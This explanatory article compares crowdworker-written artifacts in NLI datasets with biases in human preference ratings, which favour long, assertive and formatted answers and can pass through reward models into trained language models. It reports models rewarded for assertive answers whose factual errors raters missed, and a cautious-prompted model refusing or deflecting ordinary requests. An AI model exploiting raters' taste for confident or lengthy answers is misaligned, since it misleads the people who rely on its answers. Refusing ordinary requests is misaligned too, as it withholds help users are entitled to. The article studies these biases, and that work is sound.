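# Bias in human preference judgments compared with artifacts in annotator-written inference data

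## How inference datasets and preference datasets are collected

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. Researchers use NLI to test how well computer systems understand language, and they train those systems on large collections of sentence pairs, many produced by paid crowdworkers. Preference data record which of two answers to the same request a human rater preferred, and developers use them to train language models to give the kind of answer that people choose.

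A model can learn the wrong patterns from either kind of data. An NLI dataset may contain annotation artifacts, which are patterns in the text that result from how it was collected and that predict the label without making it correct. In preference data, the labels themselves may be biased, because raters may prefer answers that are long, sound confident or have tidy formatting, even when those answers are no better. Following one example of each from annotation to the trained model helps show why the two problems might need different remedies.

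### Writing a sentence to fit a label

In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) built the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) from photo captions. A crowdworker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw a caption but not the photo. The worker was asked to write one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. These correspond to the labels entailment, neutral and contradiction.

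The imagined photo leads workers to treat both captions as descriptions of the same scene. Without that assumption, they couldn't tell whether "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean", since both may be true if they report different events.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, reprint one premise from the corpus with the three hypotheses a crowdworker wrote for it. The premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." For the hypothesis that had to be true, the worker wrote "There are at least three people on a loading dock." For the one that might be true, the worker wrote "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family," and for the false one, "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." Each hypothesis became a separate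 record, stored with the premise and the label of the box it was written in. Since every premise yields one hypothesis of each kind, the three labels are equally common by design. About 2,500 workers produced 570,152 pairs this way, and they tended to keep their sentences as short as the task allowed, at around seven words.

Bowman and colleagues also had other workers check about a tenth of the pairs, including the whole test set. Four of them labeled each pair, and the writer's own label counted as a fifth vote. Any label with at least three votes became the official one. It matched the writer's label in 91.2% of the pairs, so most of the labels are individually right. In 6.8% the majority went against the writer, and in the remaining 2% no label won three votes. Unchecked training pairs keep the label that the writer had to satisfy.

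Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, repeated the procedure on a wider range of text, because captions mostly describe concrete scenes. MultiNLI, their corpus, takes its premises from ten genres of written and spoken English, including government documents, telephone conversations, travel guides and fiction. The wording of the task varied with the genre, but workers still had to write one sentence that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. The corpus has 433,000 pairs. Other workers checked some of these, and the majority label matched the writer's in 92.6% of the checked pairs.

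A classifier for this task takes in a premise and a hypothesis and returns a probability for each label. Training adjusts it until the recorded label tends to receive the highest probability, but doesn't require it to compare the two sentences. One early classifier that Bowman and colleagues tried used six types of feature and reached 78.2% accuracy on the SNLI test set. Several of these types compare the sentences, for instance by counting the words they share, but one only records which words and two-word phrases occur in the hypothesis. If crowdworkers often use "not" when they need a contradiction, as in the bamboo example, a classifier gains accuracy by treating "not" as evidence of contradiction, whatever the premise. Gururangan and colleagues used such clues to classify about 67% of SNLI correctly from the hypothesis alone.

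### Choosing between finished answers

Preference collection starts from text that already exists. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used preference data to turn GPT-3, a model that continues whatever text it receives, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. Their prompts (the requests that people type to a model) came mostly from OpenAI's customers. For each prompt, raters ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst, nearly all generated by the team's own models. The raters were about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test that, among other things, compared their rankings with those of the researchers.

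A screenshot of the rating page shows an example in which the task is to summarise a news article, and the candidate summaries are about parrot research. The rater grades each summary from 1 to 7, ticks boxes for faults such as failing to follow the instruction, and then ranks the summaries, with ties allowed. In the example, a summary about parrots that imitate human speech ranks first, above one about green-winged parrots that can tell two noises apart by the order of their parts. This pair gives one preference label, which records that the first summary was preferred to the second for this prompt. A full ranking of four answers contains six such pairs, and a ranking of nine contains thirty-six.

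Raters follow written guidelines, which can change within a project. For their final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues instructed raters to count "overly long or rambling answers" against an output. They also told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness to the user, reversing the priority used when collecting the training data. A careful rater could therefore correctly rank the same two answers differently at different stages. Even under the same instructions, the raters who produced the training data agreed with one another on only 72.6% of comparisons.

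Later projects have put more effort into quality control. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected pairs of answers to the same prompt from two different models, drawn from a pool of 17. Three to five raters judged whether one answer was "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other, and gave a reason in a sentence or two. The team kept the three judgments closest to one another, averaged them, and discarded the pair if those three were still too far apart, which left 40,476 comparisons. Agreement among the remaining judgments is very high (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the team attributes this partly to the filtering, so the figure is not directly comparable with the 72.6% for InstructGPT. Such filtering removes judgments that differ from the rest but cannot detect a bias that all the raters share.

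Wang and colleagues explain that developers still pay people to compare answers, despite the cost, because some tasks have no checkable result. A program can verify the answer to a mathematics problem, but not whether a story is engaging.

### From choices to a trained model

To learn from such comparisons, developers need a rule that connects choices with quality. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every answer y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that the probability of choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

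P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead raises an answer's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the predictions.

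The scores come from a reward model, which is a language model with its last layer modified to output a single number instead of predicting the next word. For each comparison, training reduces −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)), which is small when the preferred answer scores well above the rejected one and large when it scores below. Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of raters in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of raters in the held-out group with 69.6% accuracy. The models had therefore learned mostly preferences that the raters shared, at least within a small team that had passed the same screening.

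From here the reward model takes the raters' place. The language model answers a fresh prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. In its basic form, the training maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

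where π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, π₀(y | x) is the probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Raters supply no labels for the answers that the model produces at this stage. If the scores are too generous to some feature, only the penalty limits how far the language model will go in producing it.

Raters' habits of judgment could pass through the reward model into the language model. If two answers are equally good by the written guidelines but raters pick the longer one 60% of the time, a reward model that fits those choices must score the longer answer higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. The language model then gains reward for length. The formula has no separate term for the raters' taste. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) point out in *BA-DPO* that the standard methods treat every comparison as a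 noisy but unbiased measurement of the difference in quality.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), trains the language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the formula DPO is based on, which expresses an answer's reward in terms of the probabilities the language model assigns to that answer. This allows the Bradley-Terry model to be applied directly to those probabilities.

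### Whether the text or the label comes first

In SNLI, people wrote text to fit a given label, whereas in preference data they choose a label for existing text. Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) generalize this distinction in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*. When people produce one part of a record in response to another, the part that already existed is the cause and the part they produce is the effect. Imagining a change to each part shows the direction. If an SNLI crowdworker had been asked for a true caption instead of a false one, they would have written a different sentence, but editing the label in the finished file would not change the text. Similarly, showing a preference rater a different answer might change their choice, but editing the recorded choice would not change either answer.

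Jin and colleagues apply the distinction mainly to other questions, such as when extra unlabelled text improves a model, but it also shows where human habits enter the data. Crowdworkers' writing habits affect the hypotheses they write, while raters' judging habits affect the labels they assign.

Whether the label or the text comes first depends on the method of collection, not the task, since NLI data can also be collected by labelling finished pairs. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) call datasets "elicited" if people wrote the hypotheses and "judged" if people only labelled pairs that were put together automatically. Their two elicited datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, had the largest clues in the hypothesis relative to guessing the most common label, though they warn that there is no general trend by method of construction.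 The datasets also differ in their source texts and number of labels, so the effect of the order is hard to isolate.

Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020), in *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, compared two ways of collecting inference data. In the first, crowdworkers wrote hypotheses to specification, as for MultiNLI. In the second, software searched news text and Wikipedia for similar sentences, or translated sentences from other languages, and crowdworkers labelled the resulting pairs. Each method had the same budget for a given source of text, which paid for about 3,000 written examples or about twice as many labelled ones. In the written news data, the words most strongly associated with contradiction were "never", "no" and "any". In the labelled data, negation words were no longer the most strongly associated with contradiction.

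Another clue, however, was stronger in the news pairs that the software had matched by similarity. Premise and hypothesis shared 47% of their distinct words on average when the label was entailment and 22% when it was contradiction, compared with 24% and 18% in the written news data. Models also learned less from the matched pairs. The stronger of the two models in the experiment averaged 52.8% accuracy over nine test sets after training on them, compared with 56.6% after training on the written data. The datasets are small, and the matched pairs probably had noisier labels. Still, the comparison suggests that labelling finished text keeps crowdworkers' phrasing out of it but doesn't make it neutral, because the process that supplied the text can leave its own patterns. Preference data are open to the same problem. If the stronger of two models also writes longer answers, length will predict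 the raters' choices even when no rater cares about length.

The difference in order has led to the claim that cleaning a dataset can remove annotation artifacts but not a bias encoded in the labels themselves. Gururangan and colleagues stress that artifacts do not make any particular NLI example incorrect; the dataset has too many sentences of certain kinds under certain labels. In principle, then, one could add, drop or reweight examples until "not" was no more common under contradiction than elsewhere, without changing any labels. This does not seem possible for a bias that raters share, because the preference labels themselves contain it, and so would a smaller or better-balanced selection of them. Ferrara and colleagues argue that the votes alone cannot separate a feature that really makes answers better from one that every rater favours to the same degree.

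## How crowdworkers' writing left clues to the label

The claim that cleaning can remove NLI artifacts depends on the clues being in the wording of crowdworkers' hypotheses and on the labels being correct. Crowdworkers' habits explain the clues in SNLI and MultiNLI well, although hypotheses that weren't written on request can also contain clues. When other people check the labels, they agree with most of them, but on a minority of pairs they keep disagreeing however many people vote.

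### Guessing the label from the hypothesis

Gururangan and colleagues got their 67% accuracy on SNLI with fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that records which words and two-word phrases a text contains. Always guessing the most common label would be right for only 34.3% of the test set.

MultiNLI has two test sets, one from the same genres as the training data and one from genres that appear only in testing. fastText scored 53.9% on the familiar genres and 52.3% on the new ones, while always guessing the most common label would score 35.4% and 35.2%. The small drop in accuracy on new genres suggests that much of what the classifier learned came from how workers did the task rather than from the topics of the premises.

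To find the words responsible, the team calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label in the training data:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

The numerator is how often the word and the label occur together, and the denominator is how often they would if they were unrelated. A PMI of zero means the word makes the label neither more nor less likely. Since each label covers a third of SNLI, a word found only in contradictions would have a PMI of log 3, or about 1.1, with that label.

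Ranking words by plain PMI would put many rare words at the top, because a word that occurs only five times can easily fall under one label by chance. The team therefore added 100 to every count. With this change, a word that occurs five times, always in contradictions, has a PMI of only about 0.03, while a word that occurs 5,000 times, 88% of them in contradictions, still has a PMI of about 0.93.

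### The habits behind the words

The top words in each list fit simple ways of doing the task. A true statement stays true when it is made less specific, and the words most typical of entailment are general ones such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", which could replace "dog", "guitar" and "beach". Workers also seem to have swapped exact numbers for "some" or "at least", and to have left out gender.

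A neutral hypothesis has to add something the premise leaves open. Workers often added an adjective ("tall", "sad"), a superlative ("favorite"), or a clause giving a reason or purpose, so the word "because" is a sign of the neutral label.

To write contradictions, crowdworkers used "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing". They also described people as sleeping, which contradicts most photo captions because they describe somebody doing something a sleeping person can't do. "Cat" is another sign of contradiction in SNLI, probably because so many of the photos show dogs.

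Each of the five words most typical of contradiction in SNLI appears in at most 3.2% of contradictions, so the classifier's accuracy comes from many small clues. Some of these clues are very reliable when they occur. Poliak and colleagues counted 52 occurrences of "Nobody", all labelled contradiction, and 108 of "sleeping", 88% of them labelled contradiction. They point out that the task did not guide workers towards less obvious sentences or reward them for writing any.

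The length of a hypothesis is also a clue to its label. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis has nine tokens (words and punctuation marks), whereas 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer. About half of all hypotheses with twelve or more tokens are neutral. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that workers produced many entailments by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, every word occurs in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. Length predicts the label less well in MultiNLI, possibly because its genres vary more.

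The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. SNLI's guidelines gave the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", with "There are animals outdoors" as the sample entailment. "Animal" and "outdoors" are both among the five words most typical of entailment. The sample neutral sentence, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", adds a purpose. Gururangan and colleagues think that the example probably primed the workers, but they did not compare workers who had seen different examples. Priming also can't explain all of the habits, because workers used negation freely even though the sample contradiction, "The pets are sitting on a couch", contains none. MultiNLI's instructions had different examples for each genre, and negation is at least as prominent in that dataset.

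These clues affect how researchers interpret a model's score. Gururangan and colleagues divided each test set into "easy" examples, which fastText had classified correctly without the premise, and "hard" ones, which it had not. They then tested three models that were given both sentences. The best, a neural network called DIIN, scored 86.5% on the full SNLI test set, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. On the familiar genres of MultiNLI, it scored 87.6% on the easy part and 64.1% on the hard part. One would expect this gap from a model that relies on the clues, but the easy examples may also be simpler in other ways. Nor does fastText's success without the premise establish by itself how a model given both sentences reaches its answers.

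### Hypotheses that nobody wrote to fit a label

If writing hypotheses to fit a given label created the clues, the clues should be weaker in datasets where nobody wrote that way. Poliak and colleagues trained a hypothesis-only baseline, a classifier that never sees the premise, on ten datasets. Their baseline, a neural network that processes words in order, did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten. The scores below are for the test sets, except for MultiNLI, where they are for development examples from genres that also appear in the training data.

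| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Source of the labels | Hypothesis-only accuracy | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Crowdworkers wrote them to fit a label | The writing task | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI | Crowdworkers wrote them to fit a label | The writing task | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SciTail | Science questions and answers turned into statements | Crowdworkers' judgments | 66.6% | 60.0% |
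| JOCI | Software generated them | Crowdworkers' judgments | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| ADD-1 | An adjective added to or removed from a premise | Crowdworkers' judgments | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| SICK | Rules applied to existing sentences | Crowdworkers' judgments | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | Simplified photo captions | Crowdworkers' judgments | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| SPR | Templates | Annotations for an earlier task | 86.6% | 65.4% |
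| FN+ | One word of the premise replaced | Annotations for an earlier task | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| DPR | A pronoun in the premise replaced | Annotations for an earlier task | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The five datasets in which people only judged the examples mostly support the idea that the clues come from the writing. On three of them, the classifier did no better than giving every example the same label, and on the other two it did five to seven points better. MPE is especially comparable to SNLI because its hypotheses come from the same collection of photo captions as SNLI's premises. The most frequent word on MPE's list for contradiction is "sitting", but only 51% of its 88 occurrences are labeled contradiction.

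However, dataset size confounds this comparison. SNLI has about 550,000 pairs, while MPE and SICK have about 10,000 each and ADD-1 has 5,000, so the classifier had far less data from which to learn any clues in the three smaller datasets.

Hypotheses not written by crowdworkers can also reveal the label. The gain on SPR was slightly larger, in percentage points, than on MultiNLI. SPR's hypotheses state that something in a sentence had a certain property, such as being sentient. The classifier correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected the same statement about a campaign, which requires only general knowledge of experts and campaigns. Poliak and colleagues do not consider relying on such knowledge strictly wrong, but it makes those examples poor tests of inference.

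In FN+, bad grammar was the clue that a hypothesis was not entailed. Software had created the non-entailments by replacing a word with an unsuitable one, which often made the sentence ungrammatical ("That is the way the system creations"). In a hand-checked sample, 88% of the hypotheses that the classifier correctly labelled as entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it correctly labelled as not entailed.

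Another test of the explanation is whether clues learned from one dataset work on another. In *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset Generalization*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019) trained a hypothesis-only model on SNLI and scored it by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random example of a label above a random example of a different label. Guessing gives 0.5. The model reached 0.85 on SNLI and about 0.63 on MultiNLI, which had different workers and source texts. People given the same kind of writing task had evidently fallen into some of the same habits.

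Zhang and colleagues used a part of JOCI whose premises come from SNLI but whose hypotheses do not. The model scored 0.51 on it, and a model trained on MultiNLI hypotheses scored 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. The clues disappeared without the crowdworkers' hypotheses, even though the premises were the same kind of caption.

The SNLI model scored 0.625 on SICK, although nobody had written SICK's hypotheses to fit a label and Poliak and colleagues had found no clues there. The rules that produced SICK's sentences had apparently left patterns like those in the crowdworkers' writing, and a classifier trained on SICK alone had not learned them. If a classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label, that is therefore weak evidence that a small dataset is free of clues.

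### Labelling retrieved sentences instead

Vania and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of writing by comparing written hypotheses with retrieved or translated pairs. Their hypothesis-only results suggest that the familiar clues weaken when workers don't write the hypotheses.

A hypothesis-only model trained on 2,750 pairs from MultiNLI scored 46.5% on the new test set of written hypotheses for news and 50.4% on the one for Wikipedia, where the most common label made up 38.1% and 35.5%. On the three sets of retrieved or translated pairs, it scored between 33.3% and 38.4%, below the share of the most common label in each. A model trained on the newly written news hypotheses showed the same pattern. Habits that carried over from one group of writers to another were of little use for predicting the labels of sentences written for other purposes.

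Models trained on the retrieved or translated pairs also did no better on their own test sets than always guessing the most common label. The model trained on the written Wikipedia hypotheses did no better either, even though its test set contained many clues that the MultiNLI model could use. With about 2,700 training pairs and fewer than 250 test pairs, such a failure is weak evidence that artifacts are absent. Vania and colleagues also caution that the low scores on the retrieved and translated pairs may reflect poorer data rather than a lack of artifacts.

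Some new clues had appeared in the pairs retrieved from Wikipedia, where the words most typical of contradiction were "census", "population" and "2010". This is probably because the search had matched census sentences about different places, whose figures naturally conflict. A hypothesis-only test also can't detect the greater overlap between premise and hypothesis in entailed pairs, since measuring overlap requires both sentences.

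Collecting pairs without having workers write them had considerable drawbacks. Individual workers agreed with the majority label about 73% to 74% of the time on the retrieved and translated pairs, compared with 76% to 79% on the written ones. Vania and colleagues also trained models on each dataset before training them on five other language tasks. For RoBERTa, the stronger of the two models, training first on written data changed the average score by less than a point, while training first on the other data lowered it by between 3.7 and 5.3 points. The weaker model, BERT, gained slightly from every dataset. The team concluded that writing remained the best method known, despite its artifacts.

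Changing the writing task may be more promising than abandoning it, but it can also backfire. *OCNLI* (Hu, Richardson and colleagues, 2020) collected Chinese inference data from 145 students of Chinese or other languages, who were hardly careless or untrained writers. The team asked some of them for three hypotheses per label instead of one, expecting that they would run out of easy ideas and become more inventive. The resulting pairs were harder for models that saw both sentences, but the label was also easier to predict from the hypothesis alone, and words for "no" and "not" were again unusually common in contradictions. The team then offered a bonus for varied sentences and, in another version of the task, allowed a negation word in only one of every three contradictions.

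### Whether the labels are right

fastText's 67.0% on SNLI is a score against labels that at least three of five people supported. The clues therefore predict the label that most people give after seeing both sentences, and wrong labels are not needed to explain them.

The majority label matched the writer's in over 90% of the checked pairs in both corpora, but the check was lenient because the writer's own label counted as a vote, so two of the four checkers were enough to confirm it. All five labels agreed in only about 58% of pairs in each corpus. Bowman and colleagues found higher agreement for contradiction (0.77) than for neutral (0.60), on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. For MultiNLI, Williams and colleagues labelled 1% of the checked pairs themselves and paid checkers a $1 bonus each time they chose the same label, which rewarded care but also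 reading the sentences as the researchers did.

A majority vote makes sense if each pair has one right answer and the dissenting votes are mistakes. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested that assumption in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*. They took 100 pairs from each of five datasets, including SNLI and MultiNLI, and asked 50 people per pair to mark on a sliding scale how likely the hypothesis was to be true. After removing unreliable workers and unusable pairs, they kept 496 pairs with an average of 39 judgments each.

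If people's judgments differed only because of errors around one shared answer, they should form a single cluster. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted both a single bell curve and a mixture of several to most of the judgments on each pair, then checked which better predicted ten judgments they had held back. For most pairs, one curve was enough. For 20% of pairs, the mixture had a second cluster with more than a fifth of the weight, and where the two models differed, the mixture usually predicted the held-back judgments better. For example, people were divided over whether swatting something has to be forceful.

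Missing context may not explain the disagreement, because giving people more of it did not make them agree more. In a separate experiment, the variance of the judgments was 0.34 when people compared single words, 0.41 when they compared sentences, and 0.56 when the premise was a whole paragraph. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski treat this result as preliminary, since longer texts are also more tiring to judge.

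The new judgments agreed with the published labels less often than the original checks had. After the researchers converted the sliding-scale ratings into three labels, the majority label matched the published one for 79% of the SNLI pairs and 71% of the MultiNLI pairs. These figures are not directly comparable with those from the original checks, because the pairs came from the mostly unchecked training data, the samples were small, and the researchers chose the cut-off points on the scale.

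Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, kept the original three label categories and collected 100 new judgments for each of about 3,100 SNLI and MultiNLI development pairs in which only three of the first five labels had agreed. The new majority label differed from the old one in 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MultiNLI pairs.

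Some of these changes look like corrections. One premise describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis says she is listening to music. Three of the first five people had called this an entailment, but 93 of the next 100 called it neutral. Another premise, though, describes someone gliding with a huge parachute at sunrise, and the hypothesis says the person "is falling to safety with the parachute". The 100 new votes on this pair split evenly between entailment and neutral.

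People sometimes keep disagreeing even when only one answer is reasonable. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes inference pairs on which people disagreed because they found it hard to imagine a different scenario, though typically only one label was correct. Collecting many votes can show that opinion is divided, but deciding whether one side is wrong requires a standard other than the votes.

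Doubtful labels are too few to account for the artifacts. The label changes that Nie and colleagues found affect 3.8% of the pairs in SNLI's development set and 5.1% in the MultiNLI set they used. They did not recheck pairs with stronger agreement, so the full figures may be somewhat higher, but fastText beat always guessing the most common label on SNLI by nearly 33 points. Rebalancing the wording would not fix doubtful labels, which are a separate defect. The parachute pair would still have a single recorded label that only half of the people asked agreed with.

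## How raters' judgments favour assertive, long and formatted answers

People who check SNLI pairs mostly agree with the recorded labels. In preference data the labels are in doubt, and counting raters' choices can't show whether they are right, because a long or confident answer may also be the better one. Researchers can help resolve this by deliberately varying the style of answers and comparing raters' judgments with a separate check of the same kind of answers. They have done this for assertiveness, but the evidence on length and formatting comes mainly from correlations in ratings and votes.

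### Assertive answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone leads people to overlook mistakes. They had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They added one of four instructions to some of the prompts and did not show it to the raters. The instructions were to be cautious and uncertain, as if the topic were unfamiliar; to be authoritative and persuasive; to use very simple language; or to use very complex language. The models produced 1,500 outputs in total, including those with no added instruction.

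Three separate groups of crowdworkers judged these answers. The first scored each answer's overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The second looked for specific kinds of error, and the third rated how assertive and complex the answer was. The researchers checked 300 answers for each kind of error themselves, because a hidden instruction could also change how many mistakes a model really made.

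The table gives the percentage of answers with a factual error (a false statement) and the percentage with an inconsistency (a misreport of something in the prompt). It excludes refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Factual errors, raters | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistencies, raters | Inconsistencies, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
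| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

The researchers found about twice as many factual errors in the assertive answers as in the cautious ones, but the raters found fewer in the assertive answers. The raters reported about a tenth as many errors as the researchers did in assertive answers and more than half as many in cautious ones. Complex language had no comparable effect on how many factual errors the raters reported.

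Part of the general shortfall may come from how the team combined judgments. In a similar experiment, they took the most common of four verdicts on each answer, so an error that only one person noticed would not count. This alone would not explain why the shortfall was so much larger for assertive answers.

The researchers' own checks are less reliable. They describe their labels as a useful but not strictly unbiased estimate of the true error rates. They knew what they expected to find, and an assertive answer is easy to recognise. If the 300 answers were spread evenly over the five conditions, each percentage is based on at most 60 answers, so chance could shift it by several points.

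The hidden instructions changed more than the tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer factual claims, which left less to get wrong. The cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. One model given this instruction was asked how to make sloe gin, but it explained how to make ordinary gin and suggested looking elsewhere for a recipe. A low quality score for such an answer may not reflect a dislike of its tone.

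Answers written under the assertive instruction scored slightly higher for overall quality than those written without an instruction, and the cautious ones scored lowest. Ratings of assertiveness correlated with ratings of quality at 0.68, compared with 0.53 for complexity. Hosking and colleagues leave the causal direction open, because good answers may come across as more assertive. The wording of the question makes this more likely, since raters judged how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was, and someone who thinks an answer is good has a reason to call it persuasive.

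The link also varied between models. Command 52B, a commercial model, sounded less assertive than Llama 2 13B at the same level of quality. Llama 2 was trained with reinforcement learning from human preferences. The team treats the difference as preliminary evidence that such training increases assertiveness faster than quality, but the two models differ in many other ways.

An earlier experiment in the same work suggests that factual errors affect quality scores less than one might expect, even when people notice them. It covered 900 outputs, including reference texts, and again used different people to look for errors and to score quality. Refusals lowered the score most, while factual errors and inconsistencies lowered it by much less.

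That experiment also included some answers written for a different prompt. Raters scored these below the answer shown beside them more than 97% of the time, so most were paying attention. But they also marked these answers as false or self-contradictory too often, even though neither fault depends on the prompt and the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. A poor overall impression had apparently affected their judgment of particular faults.

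In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) planted flaws in machine-written answers and had crowdworkers, experts and language models rate them. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. This fits the low weight that factual errors had in the earlier experiment, although it does not test assertiveness directly.

### When longer answers win

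Length is easy to measure and can be strongly related to human ratings. The working paper *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed ratings of 29,347 answers by 1,396 people in PRISM, a public dataset collected in late 2023. Participants wrote a prompt, saw answers from up to four models, and rated each answer from 1 to 100.

Chen and colleagues compared the scores that the same person gave to different answers to the same prompt, and adjusted for the model, the answer's position on the screen and eleven other features of the text. An answer that was one standard deviation longer received 5.56 more points. Length had the largest association with score of any feature, ahead of similarity in meaning to the prompt, at 3.69 points. The median answer had 57 words, so many of the longer answers were still short by the standards of current chatbots. Length mattered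 more when the prompt was long or the topic controversial, which suggests that people want more detail for some requests than for others.

Later in each conversation, participants compared two answers from the same model. Length still had a positive association with the rating, but a smaller one, at 1.84 points. Hosking and colleagues also found in their own data that quality scores rose with length, but only until repetition became a problem.

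Other datasets show little or no advantage for longer answers. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected human choices between answers from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model. Preferred and rejected answers did not differ discernibly in average length or in the number of different words. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) examined HH-RLHF, the AI company Anthropic's collection of about 169,000 preference pairs. Chosen texts averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, with medians of 739 and 716.

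The gap of 16 characters is about three words, which would be a modest difference in most replies. The averages appear to cover whole dialogues, which are identical up to the last reply, so the gap looks smaller in relative terms than it would for the final replies alone. An average gap near zero could also hide opposite preferences, for instance if people wanted more detail in some answers and a brief refusal in others.

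Differences in the answers and the statistics may help reconcile these findings. Bansal and colleagues set a maximum length of 128, presumably in tokens, which limited how much their answers could differ in length. All of their answers also came from one model, and in PRISM the association with length was weaker when both answers had the same source. Comparing the average lengths of winning and losing answers gives the overall difference, while Chen and colleagues estimated the association between length and ratings after adjusting for other features. If longer answers in a dataset are also more repetitive, raters could reward length and still choose the shorter answer half the time.

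How raters are asked to judge answers may also affect their judgments. Bansal and colleagues collected ratings of single answers and direct choices between the same answers. In 58% of 500 human comparisons, the ratings and the choice gave different results, counting a tie as a separate result. Their examples include people who rated the denser answer higher but chose the more accurate one in a direct comparison. Rating answers singly can't be the whole explanation for these biases, because people who vote between pairs of answers on public websites also favour longer ones.

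These analyses show how often length and approval go together, but none of them varies an answer's length while keeping its content fixed. The adjustments rule out some explanations, such as a generally better model that also writes more, but the longer answer may still have contained something useful that the analysts did not measure.

### Formatting and tone in public votes

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. Its operators rank the models by applying the Bradley-Terry model to the votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains how they extended the formula to allow for style:

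P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

β_A and β_B are the scores of the two models. The z terms are the differences between the answers in length and in the number of headers, bold passages and lists. The γ weights measure how strongly each difference is associated with winning when the models' scores are held constant.

LMSYS divides each difference between two answers by their combined total before normalising it. Twenty extra tokens therefore count for much more when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens (20/60, or 0.33) than when they have 500 and 520 (20/1,020, or 0.02).

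Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031, headers at 0.024 and bold text at 0.019. In an otherwise even contest, an increase of one unit in normalised length would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%, while the same increase for lists would raise it to just under 51%. When the analysts left length out of the formula, the weight for lists rose to 0.111. Answers with more lists also tend to be longer, so an analysis of formatting alone would attribute some of the effect of length to formatting.

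Adjusting for both length and formatting moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Adjusting for formatting alone would have put Claude 3 Opus 8th, and adjusting for length alone, 14th. A feature with a small weight can still affect a model's rank if the model uses it much more or less than its competitors, especially when their scores are close.

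LMSYS cautioned that the analysis is observational. If a model explains its reasoning step by step, for example, the explanation may improve the answer as well as lengthen it, so adjusting for length could take away credit the model deserved. The team said it hoped to run randomised trials to measure the effects of length and formatting.

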